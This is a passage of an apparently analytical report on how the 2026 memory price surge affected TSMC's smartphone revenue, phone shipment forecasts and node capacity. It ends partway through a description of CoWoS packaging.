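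TSMC's revenue by region is only weak evidence of the memory shortage's effect. Revenue from customers based in China, measured in NT$, grew 38% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell 12% in the second. The shortage may have contributed to the reversal, since several makers of cheaper phones are based there. However, TSMC assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, so its revenue from a Qualcomm processor counts as American even if Qualcomm sells the processor to a Chinese phone brand. Chinese companies also order many chips that have nothing to do with phones.

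TSMC also could not make as many wafers as its customers wanted. If a phone maker asked for more N3 wafers than TSMC could supply, its spending would be limited by TSMC's capacity rather than by its own demand. Some of the third-quarter weakness could then have come from a shortage of wafers rather than of memory. If HPC customers instead bought wafers that phone customers had given up, TSMC's smartphone revenue would fall and its HPC revenue would rise, but its total would hardly change.

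The size of any loss to TSMC depends almost entirely on how much phone customers would have spent if memory had stayed cheap, which is the biggest unknown. If phone revenue would otherwise have been flat, the shortfall in the third quarter was about $0.2 billion. With 5% growth, the shortfall was about $0.7 billion. With growth at the 2025 rate of 15%, it was about $1.7 billion, or 3.6% of TSMC's revenue that quarter.

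The assumption of 15% growth is probably too high for a mature market, and 2025 may have been an unusually good year. It also implies, oddly, that the shortage helped TSMC in the first half of 2026, when phone revenue grew faster than 15%. Some customers may have bought processors early because they were worried about tariffs or further shortages, and then needed fewer in the third quarter. TSMC's revenue figures fit that explanation, but they fit a delayed fall in demand just as well.

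## What phone shipment data show

Research firms now expect phone makers to ship 12% to 14% fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025. In January, Wei expected very little growth. Cheap phones account for most of the decline. Sales of expensive phones rose in the first half of the year and were probably close to flat in the third quarter, so his premise about them has proved much more accurate than his forecast for the market.

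### The same price rise in a cheap phone and an expensive one

A phone's bill of materials is the total cost of its parts. The effect of a memory price rise on that total depends on how much of it was memory to begin with:

percentage rise in parts cost = memory's old share × percentage rise in memory prices

Memory made up 20% of the parts cost of a low-end phone in the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint figures in Baburajan's (2026) *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*. Counterpoint's *Accessible Flagship Smartphones Might Be the Best Value for Consumers in 2026* uses the example of an expensive phone with a wholesale price of about $800. Memory had grown to as much as 40% of that phone's parts cost, three times its share a year earlier. Counterpoint expected the parts to cost over $150 more by mid-2026 than in early 2025. If the prices of the other parts didn't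 change, the phone's parts cost about $340 in early 2025, including $45 for memory.

By the third quarter of 2026, memory cost about 350% more than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The table applies that rise to both phones. The cheap phone's $150 price and $100 parts cost are assumptions.

| | Cheap phone | Expensive phone |
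|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $150 | $800 |
| Parts cost before the rise | $100 | $340 |
| Memory before the rise | $20 | $45 |
| Memory after the rise | $90 | $203 |
| Added cost | $70 | $158 |
| Added cost as a share of the price | 47% | 20% |
| Price minus parts, before | $50 | $460 |
| Price minus parts, after | −$20 | $302 |

In the example, memory ends up as 53% of the cheap phone's parts cost and 41% of the expensive one's. Counterpoint's estimates are 54% and 40%, so the example is close to what phone makers faced. IDC's estimate for cheap phones is higher, at over 65% in the second quarter (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026*).

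The maker of the cheap phone now loses money on parts alone, before paying for assembly, marketing or research. It has to raise the price by almost half, fit less memory or drop the model. The maker of the expensive phone could leave its price unchanged and still have $302 left after buying the parts. These costs give Wei's premise a sound basis.

But 20% of the price is a lot to absorb, and memory was adding much less to phone costs when he spoke. In December 2025 Counterpoint estimated that higher DRAM prices had raised the parts cost of high-end phones by about 10%, according to MacTech's *Global smartphone shipments in 2026 predicted to shrink 2.1%* (2025). By August TrendForce expected the parts for a 256-gigabyte iPhone 18 Pro to cost about 38% more than those for the previous model. Memory's share of the iPhone's parts cost had risen from around 10% to 34% in a year, and TrendForce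 expected it to pass 40% in the first half of 2027, according to The Standard's *Apple to sacrifice margins to sustain shipments*.

Mid-range phones only partly fit Wei's argument. Counterpoint puts memory at nearly half the component cost of phones that sell for $400 to $600 wholesale, close to its share in cheap phones. Makers of mid-range phones have more margin to give up than makers of $150 phones, but far less than Apple.

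### Forecasts and outcomes

Wei's forecast of "very minimal" unit growth was slightly more optimistic than the research firms' forecasts. Counterpoint expected a fall of 2.1% in 2026, and IDC (2025) had set out a moderate downside scenario with a fall of 2.9%. TrendForce, which forecasts production, lowered its figure again on 26 December and warned in its *Smartphone Market Bulletin* (2025) that the decline might widen. Macquarie's forecast of an 11.6% fall in sales was much more pessimistic than the others and turned out to be the closest.

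IDC abandoned its mild scenario within six weeks of Wei's remarks. *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) forecast a 12.9% drop, and in August IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecast a larger one. Counterpoint later forecast a 14.3% drop in 2026 (IT之家, *Counterpoint预测2026年全球智能手机出货量下降14.3%，三星、华为逆势增长*, 2026) and a further 6% drop in 2027 (IT之家, *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%*, 2026). Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* reports forecasts from Omdia, another research firm.

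| Forecaster | Known in January 2026 | February or March | August | November or December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | −2.9% (downside scenario) | −12.9% | −16.7% | −14.0% |
| Counterpoint | −2.1% | – | −14.3% | −13.9% |
| Omdia | – | −7% | – | −12% |
| Macquarie | −11.6% | – | – | – |

For the first half of the year, the more pessimistic forecasts looked overdone. Popal, Scarsella and colleagues (2026), in *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026*, put the first-quarter decline in shipments at 4.1%, while Omdia found slight growth. Counterpoint reported year-on-year declines of 11% in the second quarter (Newsquawk, *Global smartphone shipments fell 11% Y/Y in Q2*) and 20% in the third (Singh, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*).

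| Quarter of 2026 | Phones shipped (IDC) | Change on a year earlier: IDC | Counterpoint | Omdia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 289.7 million | −4.1% | – | +1% |
| Second | 277.5 million | −6.7% | −11% | −4% |
| Third | 255.3 million | −22.0% | −20% | −20% |

IDC called the third-quarter fall the steepest on record. TSMC's smartphone revenue slipped by only about 2% in US dollars that quarter.

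IDC's full-year forecast implies that makers will ship about 268 million phones in the fourth quarter, roughly a fifth fewer than a year earlier. That is a smaller drop than the 27.2% IDC forecast in August for the second half. Wei's forecast for phones was at least 12 percentage points too high by all three firms' current estimates.

Forecasts for 2027, the year that the "no impact" remark mainly concerned, have worsened almost continuously. In February IDC (2026) expected shipments to grow by 1.9% in 2027. It now expects them to fall by 12.6%, to 953 million phones, the lowest annual total since 2012. Counterpoint forecast a fall of 1.4% in August and 6% in November. Over 2026 and 2027, IDC expects the market to lose a quarter of its volume and Counterpoint about a fifth.

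### Which phones disappeared

The most direct evidence on expensive phones comes from Counterpoint Research's *Premium Smartphone Share in Overall Market Hits H1 Record* (2026), which counts a phone as premium if its wholesale price is at least $600. It reports that unit sales of premium phones rose 5% in the first half of 2026 and that their share of the market rose from 25% to 29%. Sales of all other phones must therefore have fallen by about 14%, though because the shares are rounded, the drop could be anywhere from 10% to 19%.

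Shipments of the cheapest phones fell far more. Makers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and IDC found that shipments in this price range were almost 60% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, as GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports.

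Subtracting those figures from IDC's totals shows that shipments of phones above $200 would rise by 5%, from about 734 million in 2025 to 773 million in 2027, while the whole market shrank by a quarter. If IDC is right, the cheapest phones will account for more than the entire decline.

Rising prices exaggerate this contrast, though. A phone that cost $180 in 2025 and costs $230 in 2027 moves from the lower band to the higher one, even if the phone itself is unchanged. Price increases also push phones past Counterpoint's $600 line, so the 5% growth in premium sales probably includes some phones that were not premium a year earlier. Such phones do not necessarily bring TSMC more business, because each still needs one processor, and not necessarily a better one.

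Figures by maker don't have this problem, but they are only a rough guide to price because most large makers sell both cheap and expensive phones. The table combines IDC's estimates for the second quarter with Omdia's for the third. Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo are Chinese brands that depend heavily on cheap and mid-range phones.

| Maker | Second quarter, change on a year earlier (IDC) | Third quarter, change on a year earlier (Omdia) |
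|---|---|---|
| Samsung | +8.1% | −5% |
| Apple | +15.3% | 0% |
| Xiaomi | −26.3% | −29% |
| OPPO | −17.5% | −39% |
| vivo | −19.4% | −33% |

Apple sells few cheap phones, so its shipments are the best proxy for the expensive end of the market. In the third quarter they were flat, while the whole market shrank by a fifth. Samsung's shipments are harder to interpret. Omdia attributes their resilience partly to the Galaxy A series of cheap and mid-range phones, which gained from rivals' memory shortages and price increases. According to TrendForce's November analysis, as reported by Baburajan, Samsung was cutting production after unsold flagship phones had piled up.

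Huawei also grew, by 20.9% in the second quarter according to IDC, and Counterpoint expects 12% growth for the year. TSMC benefits little from this because US export controls have kept it from making Huawei's processors since 2020. When a Chinese buyer chooses a Huawei phone over a Xiaomi with a Qualcomm chip, TSMC can lose an order even though total phone shipments stay the same.

The regional figures fit the same pattern. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that shipments would fall 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped in the first quarter cost over $800, and 23% in the Middle East and Africa. Omdia found that shipments to Africa fell 39% year over year in the third quarter.

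### Why expensive phones held up

The figures are consistent with Wei's explanation that people who buy expensive phones care less about component prices, but the makers' access to memory also protected these phones. In December 2025 IDC pointed out that Apple and Samsung had the cash and long-term agreements to secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. Smaller brands had to pay more for memory or go without. Some of the gap between expensive and cheap phones may therefore reflect who could get memory. Supplies that Apple and Samsung had secured by the end of 2025 would run out between late 2026 and late 2027.

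Apple could also shield its buyers from part of the increase. TrendForce considered higher iPhone prices unavoidable but expected Apple to accept lower margins to keep shipments up (*iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%*, 2026). Installment plans and trade-ins also soften price increases, and they are more common in rich countries.

Some of the demand in 2026 also came from purchases made early to avoid price increases. IDC attributed Apple's record second quarter partly to fear of such increases, and Omdia found that sellers had stocked up on iPhones before prices went up. Counterpoint expects this early buying to hold Apple back in 2027, when it forecasts a 4% fall in Apple's shipments and a 3% fall in Samsung's. Those declines are small compared with the rest of the market's, but the two companies sell 84% of premium phones.

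### Units and revenue

Shipments of expensive phones held up through the first half of 2026, and revenue from them almost certainly did too, since prices rose. In *Reshuffling the BoM Component-Cost Dynamics Amid Memory Price Spikes*, Counterpoint observed that increases in starting prices spread to premium phones in the second quarter. Apple's shipments were level in the third quarter, which suggests that premium shipments were flat and revenue rose, but this is less certain without sales by price band.

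IDC expects phone shipments across the whole market to fall 14% in 2026 and the average price to rise 28.7%, to $586. Together, these changes imply revenue growth of about 11%. In February, IDC had forecast a 0.5% fall in revenue, so it underestimated how far phone makers would raise prices and drop cheap models.

TSMC may receive very little of the extra money. The average phone price rises by about $131, and in the worked example memory alone added $70 to the cost of a cheap phone and $158 to the cost of an expensive one, so much of the increase in phone revenue pays for memory. TSMC gains only if phone makers buy more processors or better ones. Counterpoint instead expected Chinese brands to use older processors to save money, and IDC found makers repackaging old models and going back to 4G versions to keep prices below $200.

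### From phones to processors and wafers

Research firms have to estimate most of these figures. Apple stopped publishing iPhone unit sales in 2018, and the firms rely on company reports and on contacts among suppliers, distributors and retailers. They disclose little about their methods. They also measure different things. IDC counts new phones when makers ship them under their own brands, and leaves out refurbished ones. Shipments include phones that are still unsold in shops. Counterpoint's premium figures count sales, while TrendForce forecasts production.

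The firms can disagree sharply about a single maker. For the second quarter, IDC estimated that Apple's shipments had grown by 15.3%, while Counterpoint estimated 3%. The firms also revise their earlier estimates. Omdia first put the market's second-quarter decline at 4%, but had changed this to 6% by October, according to DoNews' *Omdia：2026年第三季度全球智能手机市场下滑20%*. For the third quarter, IDC's and Omdia's shipment totals differed by less than a million phones, yet IDC reported a fall of 22% and Omdia 20%, because IDC's count for the previous year was 7 to 11 million higher. A difference of two or three points between trackers therefore means little, but the gap between Apple and Xiaomi is far too large to be explained by differences in method.

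Processor shipments are one step closer to TSMC in the supply chain than phone shipments. In November, the Taiwanese technology news outlet DIGITIMES reported that phone processor shipments would fall by nearly 20% in 2026 (Wang, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, 2026). The figure counts chips rather than wafers or revenue, so a processor for a $100 phone counts the same as one for a $1,000 phone, although the second earns its manufacturer far more.

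Processor shipments would thus fall faster than phone shipments. If IDC's phone figures and the DIGITIMES estimate are both right, and chip designers shipped about one processor per phone in 2025, phone makers used about 70 million processors from their existing stock in 2026. A sudden memory shortage could have the opposite effect, leaving phone makers with unused processors, though they may have been using up a surplus that had built up that way earlier. IDC and DIGITIMES may also simply disagree about the size of the market.

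The DIGITIMES figure looks hard to reconcile with TSMC's phone revenue, which is on course to grow by about 8% in 2026 if the fourth quarter follows the seasonal pattern. If TSMC made a constant share of all phone processors, its revenue per processor would have to rise by about a third. Higher prices for new nodes could explain some of that rise, but the loss of cheap processors, which each bring in little revenue, would explain more. Early in the year, Counterpoint forecast a smaller gap between shipments and revenue, with processor shipments down 7% and revenue up by a double-digit percentage, according to Particle.news' *2026 Smartphone SoC Shipments Seen Down 7%*.

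Phone shipments and TSMC's revenue are hard to compare quarter by quarter because wafers take months to process, and the finished chips must then be packaged, tested and assembled into phones. Many of the processors in phones that shipped in the third quarter therefore left TSMC in the second quarter or earlier, when its phone revenue was still growing. If the collapse in shipments surprised phone makers, they would cut their orders afterward, and the reduction would appear in TSMC's revenue in late 2026 or 2027.

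In September 2026, Apple launched only the iPhone 18 Pro models and a folding phone, and put off the basic iPhone 18 until 2027. Some processor orders that would normally fall in the third quarter may have been delayed too, although Apple will need more chips for the iPhone 17 in the meantime.

Other makers have been ordering more than current sales justify. IDC reported that some had raised production plans in the third quarter because they expected components to be even scarcer in 2027, and warned that unsold phones could build up. In China, sales during the Singles' Day shopping festival fell 22% from a year earlier, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

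Counterpoint found that by November several large contract manufacturers had reduced capacity after the big Android brands cut their orders. Supply-chain sources cited in *Apple, Samsung, and other phone makers don't think they can sell as many phones* (Gangwar, 2026) say Vivo has lowered its shipment target from 85 million phones in 2026 to 60 million in 2027, and Xiaomi has cut its own by 25%. Apple and Samsung have also lowered their targets, though by less. If those plans stand, TSMC's phone orders will be under more pressure in 2027 than they were in 2026.

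## What customers' results and orders show

Some of TSMC's phone customers are more exposed to the memory shortage than others. Apple sells few cheap phones, while the chip designers Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek also supply processors for cheap and mid-range models. All three compete for factory space with AI customers, whose orders are growing much faster. When a customer cancels a phone order, TSMC's loss therefore depends on which customer it is and whether an AI customer can use the wafers.

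### Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek

DIGITIMES's *量跌價漲、兩極化凍結總需求 旗艦手機SoC獨木難支* (2026) compared what the three companies said about the phone market on their late-July earnings calls. Their accounts differed in detail, but they agreed that soaring memory costs had forced phone makers to change their prices and that demand had weakened for almost everything except flagships, the most expensive models. According to the article's headline, flagship processors cannot hold up the market on their own.

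The calls support Wei's premise that demand for expensive phones depends less on component prices. They are useful evidence because Apple sees its own sales, while Qualcomm and MediaTek see orders from many competing brands. But they are also evidence against applying the premise to all of TSMC's phone customers, because two of the three companies also depend on the part of the market that weakened.

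Memory costs also affect the three companies differently. Apple buys memory for its own phones and can accept a lower margin to protect its sales. Qualcomm and MediaTek sell processors to brands that set their own prices and have to find their own memory. If a brand cancels a cheap model, the chip designer loses the sale however good its processor is. TSMC is in much the same position, since it supplies the chip designers.

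Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, which buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek, had a far worse year than Apple. DIGITIMES's *記憶體漲價衝擊 2026年前三季全球手機出貨年減14% 品牌新機布局策略兩極化* (2026) estimated that global phone shipments fell 14% from a year earlier in the first nine months of 2026, and noted that the brands' price increases had made buyers even more reluctant.

Wang estimates that phone processor shipments will fall by nearly 20% in 2026. If Apple uses a fifth of all phone processors and its number does not change, shipments to other companies must fall by about a quarter. Wang also reports that expensive memory has reduced notebook sales and that industry observers expect weak demand for consumer devices through 2027.

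### TSMC's two largest customers

TSMC publishes the revenue from each customer that accounts for at least 10% of its total revenue, but doesn't name the customer. Its annual report for 2025 lists two such customers out of 534.

| Customer | 2024 revenue | 2025 revenue | Growth in NT$ | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | NT$352 billion | NT$727 billion | +106% | 12% | 19% |
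| B | NT$624 billion | NT$645 billion | +3% | 22% | 17% |
| All others | NT$1,918 billion | NT$2,437 billion | +27% | 66% | 64% |

Customer A is very probably Nvidia and customer B very probably Apple. A's purchases doubled in a year, and only a seller of AI chips is likely to have grown that fast. B was TSMC's largest customer in 2024, and its purchases in 2025 equaled more than half of the smartphone platform's revenue. No phone customer other than Apple is likely to buy that much.

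Customer B's share of TSMC's revenue fell by 5 percentage points, although it spent slightly more. In US dollars, its purchases rose by about 7%. The smartphone platform's share also fell while its revenue grew. Customer A accounted for 41% of TSMC's revenue growth in NT$, and B for 2%.

If B is Apple, these figures help estimate the share of phone revenue that comes from expensive phones, which TSMC's managers never gave. The smartphone platform brought in about NT$1,105 billion in 2025, so Apple supplied at most 58% of it. The true figure is lower because Apple also buys processors for its Macs. At least 42% of phone revenue, or about $15 billion, therefore came from other customers, including Qualcomm and MediaTek. For expensive phones to supply 80% of the total, they would have to account for at least half of that remainder. This is plausible because a flagship processor earns TSMC much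 more than a cheap one, and some of these customers' chips go into iPhones.

Given the 58% limit, TSMC's phone revenue would have fallen by at least 10% in the third quarter of 2026 if Apple's spending had stayed level and everyone else's had fallen by a quarter, in line with the processor estimate. It fell by only about 2%. Perhaps the decline was mostly in cheap processors, or the cuts had not yet reached TSMC. Apple may also have spent more. An increase of about 15% would account for the whole difference, and its move to the more expensive 2-nanometer node could explain part of that increase.

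### Steady phone orders and volatile AI orders

In January, Wei accepted his phone customers' forecasts as healthy but admitted that he was nervous about AI demand. That was the closest he came to a common view of TSMC, that Apple's orders are steady and AI orders are volatile.

TSMC's smartphone revenue fell in the first two quarters of 2026 and rose in the third, while its HPC revenue grew by at least 20% in all three. Judged by falls in revenue, phones are the more volatile business, but TSMC can predict most of the changes in phone orders because they follow the annual release of new models.

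According to *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (권, 2026), Apple presented the iPhone 18 Pro on 9 September with the A20 Pro, a processor made on TSMC's 2-nanometer node. TSMC had started volume production on that node late in 2025, so it had most of a year to increase output before the launch. The node's share of revenue jumped in the third quarter, about when processors for the new phones would have left the factories.

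Early use of new nodes also makes a customer slow to leave. On TSMC's January call, Wei said designers need two to three years to make full use of an advanced technology, and raising production takes another one to two. If Apple chose another foundry for its next processor, TSMC would probably know years before it lost the revenue. But TSMC gets no such warning of changes in iPhone demand, and even launch dates can change, as when Apple moved the basic iPhone 18 to 2027.

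AI orders are risky partly because they depend on so few companies. On TSMC's July call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said that TSMC was coming to depend on its five largest customers more than ever. Wei replied that this was "not our concern" and pointed to the many new companies entering AI. But new customers add little protection if they sell to the same buyers, and Wei describes his customers' customers as mainly cloud companies. If those companies cut their budgets together, Nvidia and a newer chip designer could both lose orders.

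TSMC's spending already depends on cloud budgets. TSMC raised its capital budget in July, and the investment research firm Morningstar attributed the increase to the largest cloud companies raising their capital budgets for 2027.

Shortages can also lead customers to order too much. A chip designer that needs 100 wafers but expects TSMC to deliver only 80% of its order has a reason to order 125. Once TSMC has enough capacity, the designer can go back to ordering 100, and TSMC loses a fifth of the order even though demand for the finished chips has not changed. Total orders can be too high even if nobody pads them. If three companies each plan to win 40% of a market, together they will order chips for 120% of it, which is why Wei discounts his customers' combined forecasts.

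Over-ordering also happens in phones, where some makers have raised their production plans for fear of shortages. But the same percentage of over-ordering matters much more to TSMC in AI, because its HPC revenue was more than three times its phone revenue by the third quarter.

The evidence for the contrast is therefore mostly about the future. Customer B's purchases grew by 3% in a year and customer A's by 106%, so A's were certainly harder to forecast. But the figures cover only two years, both good for AI, so they cannot show what happens to AI orders in a slump.

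### How TSMC decides what to build

Wei said in January that TSMC's spending in 2026 would mainly add output in 2028 and 2029, so the company has to invest years before it knows what demand will be. If it overestimates AI demand, it could have expensive factories and too few orders to fill them.

TSMC raised its planned investment during 2026. It had spent $29.8 billion on factories and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January it budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026, and in April it said it would spend close to the top of that range. It raised the budget to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, about as much as in all of 2025, and would have to spend another $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of the range.

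Wei said on TSMC's July call that the budget had increased because demand had continued to rise and equipment had become more expensive. Part of the extra money therefore buys no extra capacity. When asked what kind of demand was behind the higher budget, he answered, "It's all AI related, everything."

At the middle of the range, capital spending would grow by 52% in 2026, faster than the 44% TSMC forecasts for revenue. Huang said on TSMC's April call that revenue should grow faster than capital spending over the next several years if the company did its job right. One year does not disprove that, since the revenue comes later, but TSMC now needs more growth from future orders to justify what it has already spent. Analysts expect capital spending to rise again in 2027. The average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, according to 张, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and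 UBS $90 billion.

#### Checking whether AI demand is real

Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked the first question on TSMC's January call, about fears of an AI bubble. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei said, adding that careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster". He had spent the previous three or four months questioning his customers and all the cloud companies that buy from them.

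Wei said the cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses and financial returns. One told him that AI had improved its social media software and brought in more customers. He also checked the companies' finances and found them to be "very rich". He was more confident because AI had helped raise productivity in TSMC's own factories by 1% or 2%.

The cloud companies' answers deserve some skepticism, because they wanted TSMC to build more factories and so had a reason to sound confident. Their finances are better evidence, but only of their ability to pay, since the companies could still decide they have bought enough chips.

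TSMC's physical checks are harder to influence. In July Wei said the company was tracking the construction of AI data centers, their locations and their supply of server racks to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to US data centers to check building progress and power supplies, according to 张's translation, and Wei reported good results.

Such inspections can catch customers who order chips for buildings that do not exist. They are much less useful for predicting demand in 2028 and 2029, when most of the output from today's investment will arrive. A nearly finished data center will probably receive its chips, but its owner may not build another. On the October call, Laura Chen of Citigroup included recent funding problems among the possible limits on AI growth and asked how TSMC would avoid building too much.

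In January, Wei said AI demand looked "endless" to him, but he did not know whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but could not rule out a dip before then. Unlike some of its customers, TSMC does not finance or invest in the companies those customers sell to, so its main risks from a bubble are lost orders and the money it has invested in factories.

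#### Dividing the capacity it has

TSMC cannot end a shortage in 2026 or 2027 by building new factories, so it is trying to get more from its existing ones. It is moving production among nodes, converting equipment from N5 to N3, and raising the number of wafers each factory produces.

Wei promised in April not to "play favorites" but did not explain how TSMC decides which customers wait when orders exceed supply. In July he said TSMC was working with customers to divide wafers among different kinds of AI data-center chips, so it clearly allocates supply in some way. Huang had said in January that pricing would stay "strategic, not opportunistic", which suggests that TSMC does not simply sell scarce wafers to the highest bidder. Outsiders cannot check how strictly TSMC follows either policy.

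### Whether AI orders can replace phone orders

In total, AI demand is easily large enough to cover any likely loss in phones. HPC revenue rose by about $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the highest estimate of the third-quarter shortfall in phone revenue was about $1.7 billion. But whether the wafers suit AI customers' chips differs from node to node.

The table compares the last quarter of 2025, just before Wei's claim, with the third quarter of 2026. The revenue changes are estimates in US dollars. They assume wafers made up a constant share of TSMC's revenue, so they slightly overstate growth if packaging grew faster. The last column is a judgment based on TSMC's descriptions of its customers and capacity.

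| Node | Share of wafer revenue, Q4 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Change in revenue | Chance of reselling phone wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | – | 8% | New | Good, but not yet tested |
| N3 | 28% | 33% | About +63% | Very good |
| N5, including N4 | 35% | 28% | About +11% | Good, partly through conversion to N3 |
| N7, including N6 | 14% | 10% | About 0% | Limited |
| Older nodes | 23% | 21% | About +27% | Depends on the type of chip |

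N3 is the best match because phone chips, AI chips and the base layers of high-bandwidth memory already share it. TSMC does not normally expand a node after it reaches its planned capacity, but it made an exception for the three N3 factories that Wei described in April, and it announced a fourth in October. An AI customer already producing a chip on N3 could use more wafers without a new design.

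In the first quarter of 2026, phone revenue fell by about $1.4 billion from the previous quarter, mostly for seasonal reasons, while HPC revenue rose by about $3.4 billion. TSMC reported that its factories were busier than it had expected. N3 revenue still fell by roughly 5%, while N5 revenue rose by about 9%, so growth in other processes initially did more than N3 to offset the fall in phone revenue. N3 revenue then rose by about a third in the second quarter, even though phone revenue fell again. AI customers may have taken over, after a delay, wafers that phone customers no longer needed. But TSMC was also adding N3 capacity by converting N5 equipment, and its accounts do not separate the two effects.

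This kind of handover is a normal part of TSMC's business. When Apple moves its newest processor to N2, it needs less N3 capacity, and other customers can use what it frees up. Sunny Lin of UBS observed in January that TSMC's nodes now reach their highest revenue in their fourth or fifth year, rather than the second or third as in the past. Wei explained that a second and third wave of customers keeps arriving after the first. A phone maker that gives up N3 wafers because of expensive memory would only make such a handover happen sooner.

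**N5** is nearly as safe, because TSMC can convert some of the equipment to N3 if no AI customer wants the N5 wafers. Conversion takes time, and TSMC has not said how much of its N5 capacity it can convert. Its annual report also lists both phones and HPC as uses of N5, and describes the 4-nanometer version as important for wireless and networking chips too.

N2 may become the hardest advanced node to judge because it is new and fewer companies will have finished designs for it. N2 capacity is set to more than double in 2027, and Counterpoint expects Apple to ship fewer phones, so most of the growth will have to come from AI and other computer chips or from phone makers that have not yet moved to N2. A16, the N2-family node designed for data-center chips, was due to enter volume production in the second half of 2026 and should help.

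N7 is the weakest of TSMC's advanced nodes. Its revenue hardly changed while the company's total revenue grew by 39%. N7's 6-nanometer version still serves phones and some HPC products, but makers of the newest AI accelerators want more advanced technology. TSMC can use part of its N7 capacity to support N5 and N3 production, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk from weak N7 demand.

Demand for chips made on nodes older than 7 nanometers depends on what the chip does. Besides the processor, phones contain parts such as image sensors and display drivers, and TSMC makes some of them on these nodes. Wei said in July that AI data centers had caused a shortage of power-management chips and that sensors were scarce too. Demand for ordinary consumer chips was weak, though, and a factory that makes display drivers may not be able to switch to power chips quickly. Revenue from older nodes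 still grew by about 25% over the three quarters, despite any lost consumer orders.

AI demand may not absorb all the capacity that phone makers give up, because it is strongest at the nodes where they are least likely to cancel orders. These are N3 and N2, which Apple and other flagship makers use. The memory shortage hurts cheap phones most, and their processors tend to use older nodes.

The possible loss is still small for TSMC. N7 supplied 10% of wafer revenue in the third quarter. If phone customers canceled 25% of all N7 wafers and TSMC resold none of them, it would lose 2.5% of its wafer revenue. Its flat N7 revenue suggests that no loss this large had occurred by September.

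Reselling wafers will also become harder as the shortage of capacity eases. The new N3 factories are due to start volume production between the first half of 2027 and 2028. Wei expects capacity to remain very tight in 2027, so TSMC should still be able to resell N3 capacity freed by phone orders canceled that year. By 2028 or 2029, far fewer customers may be waiting for capacity, and some phone makers may still be struggling with expensive memory.

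### What AI demand costs phone customers

Competition from AI may affect phone makers even if TSMC treats all its customers equally. In January Brett Simpson of Arete estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by about 20% in each of the past two years, because customers had moved to newer nodes and TSMC had raised prices. Huang replied that in recent years the price increases had only offset TSMC's rising costs.

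Apple pays these higher prices early because it adopts new nodes early. In 2026 it faced both a more expensive node and a steep rise in memory costs. A phone maker with less margin to spare could respond by staying on N3 for another year.

Phone makers could also look for another supplier. In January, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked about possible partnerships between Intel's foundry business and two of TSMC's key customers, Apple and Nvidia. Wei was not worried and said changing foundries takes years. In April, Hariharan suggested that tight capacity was the main reason Tesla had signed deals with Samsung, though Wei said Tesla was still a TSMC customer.

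If Apple moved some of its chips to Intel because TSMC had no spare capacity, TSMC's phone revenue would fall because of the AI boom, but not because memory was expensive. TSMC is trying to prevent such losses. In October Wei said the company had no intention of leaving business for others. He also said it was discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC operated it.

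### Whether phone orders would protect TSMC from an AI slump

An opposing view is that TSMC should worry less about how AI can replace lost phone orders and more about keeping phone customers for when AI spending falls. Phones would give it a large business with different final buyers, and its N3 and N2 factories could make chips for both phones and AI.

Phone revenue would make up for only part of a large fall in HPC revenue. HPC brought in about $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and phones about $9.7 billion. A 30% fall in HPC revenue would cost TSMC about $9.5 billion a quarter, so phone revenue would have to almost double to replace it. The same percentage fall would have cost TSMC 17% of its total revenue in 2025, when HPC supplied 58% of revenue, and 20% in the third quarter of 2026.

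If cloud companies bought fewer AI servers, they would also need less DRAM. Memory prices might then fall, which would make phones cheaper to build and allow brands to bring back models they had dropped. Demand for phone processors would therefore tend to recover as demand for AI chips weakened, and this could offset some of TSMC's lost AI orders.

That recovery could be slow. Under their long-term contracts, cloud companies might have to keep taking memory they no longer needed, or resell it in forms that phones cannot use. A recession could also reduce both phone sales and AI spending. The phone makers most likely to benefit from cheaper memory sell cheap phones, so their orders would be more likely to fill N7 and N5 factories than the N3 and N2 factories that TSMC is building for AI.

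## What is known about packaging and data-center chips

When an AI company takes over wafers that a phone maker has given up, the chips must still be joined to memory before the company can use them. TSMC does much of this work, known as packaging, and by July 2026 it could not keep up with demand. A memory shortage can also hold up production at this stage inside TSMC's own factories. A report in August claimed that this had happened to iPhone processors.

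### How an AI chip gets its memory

Ordinary packaging puts a single chip in a protective case with contacts for a circuit board. Advanced packaging joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one. AI accelerators need it because HBM exchanges data with the processor over thousands of connections, far more than a circuit board could carry. TSMC's main version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". In outline, it works like this:

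1. A memory maker stacks thin DRAM chips on a base die, a chip that passes data between the stack and the processor.
2. TSMC makes the processors on an advanced node, tests them and cuts them from the wafer.
3. On a separate wafer, TSMC makes interposers, which are thin layers of very fine wiring.
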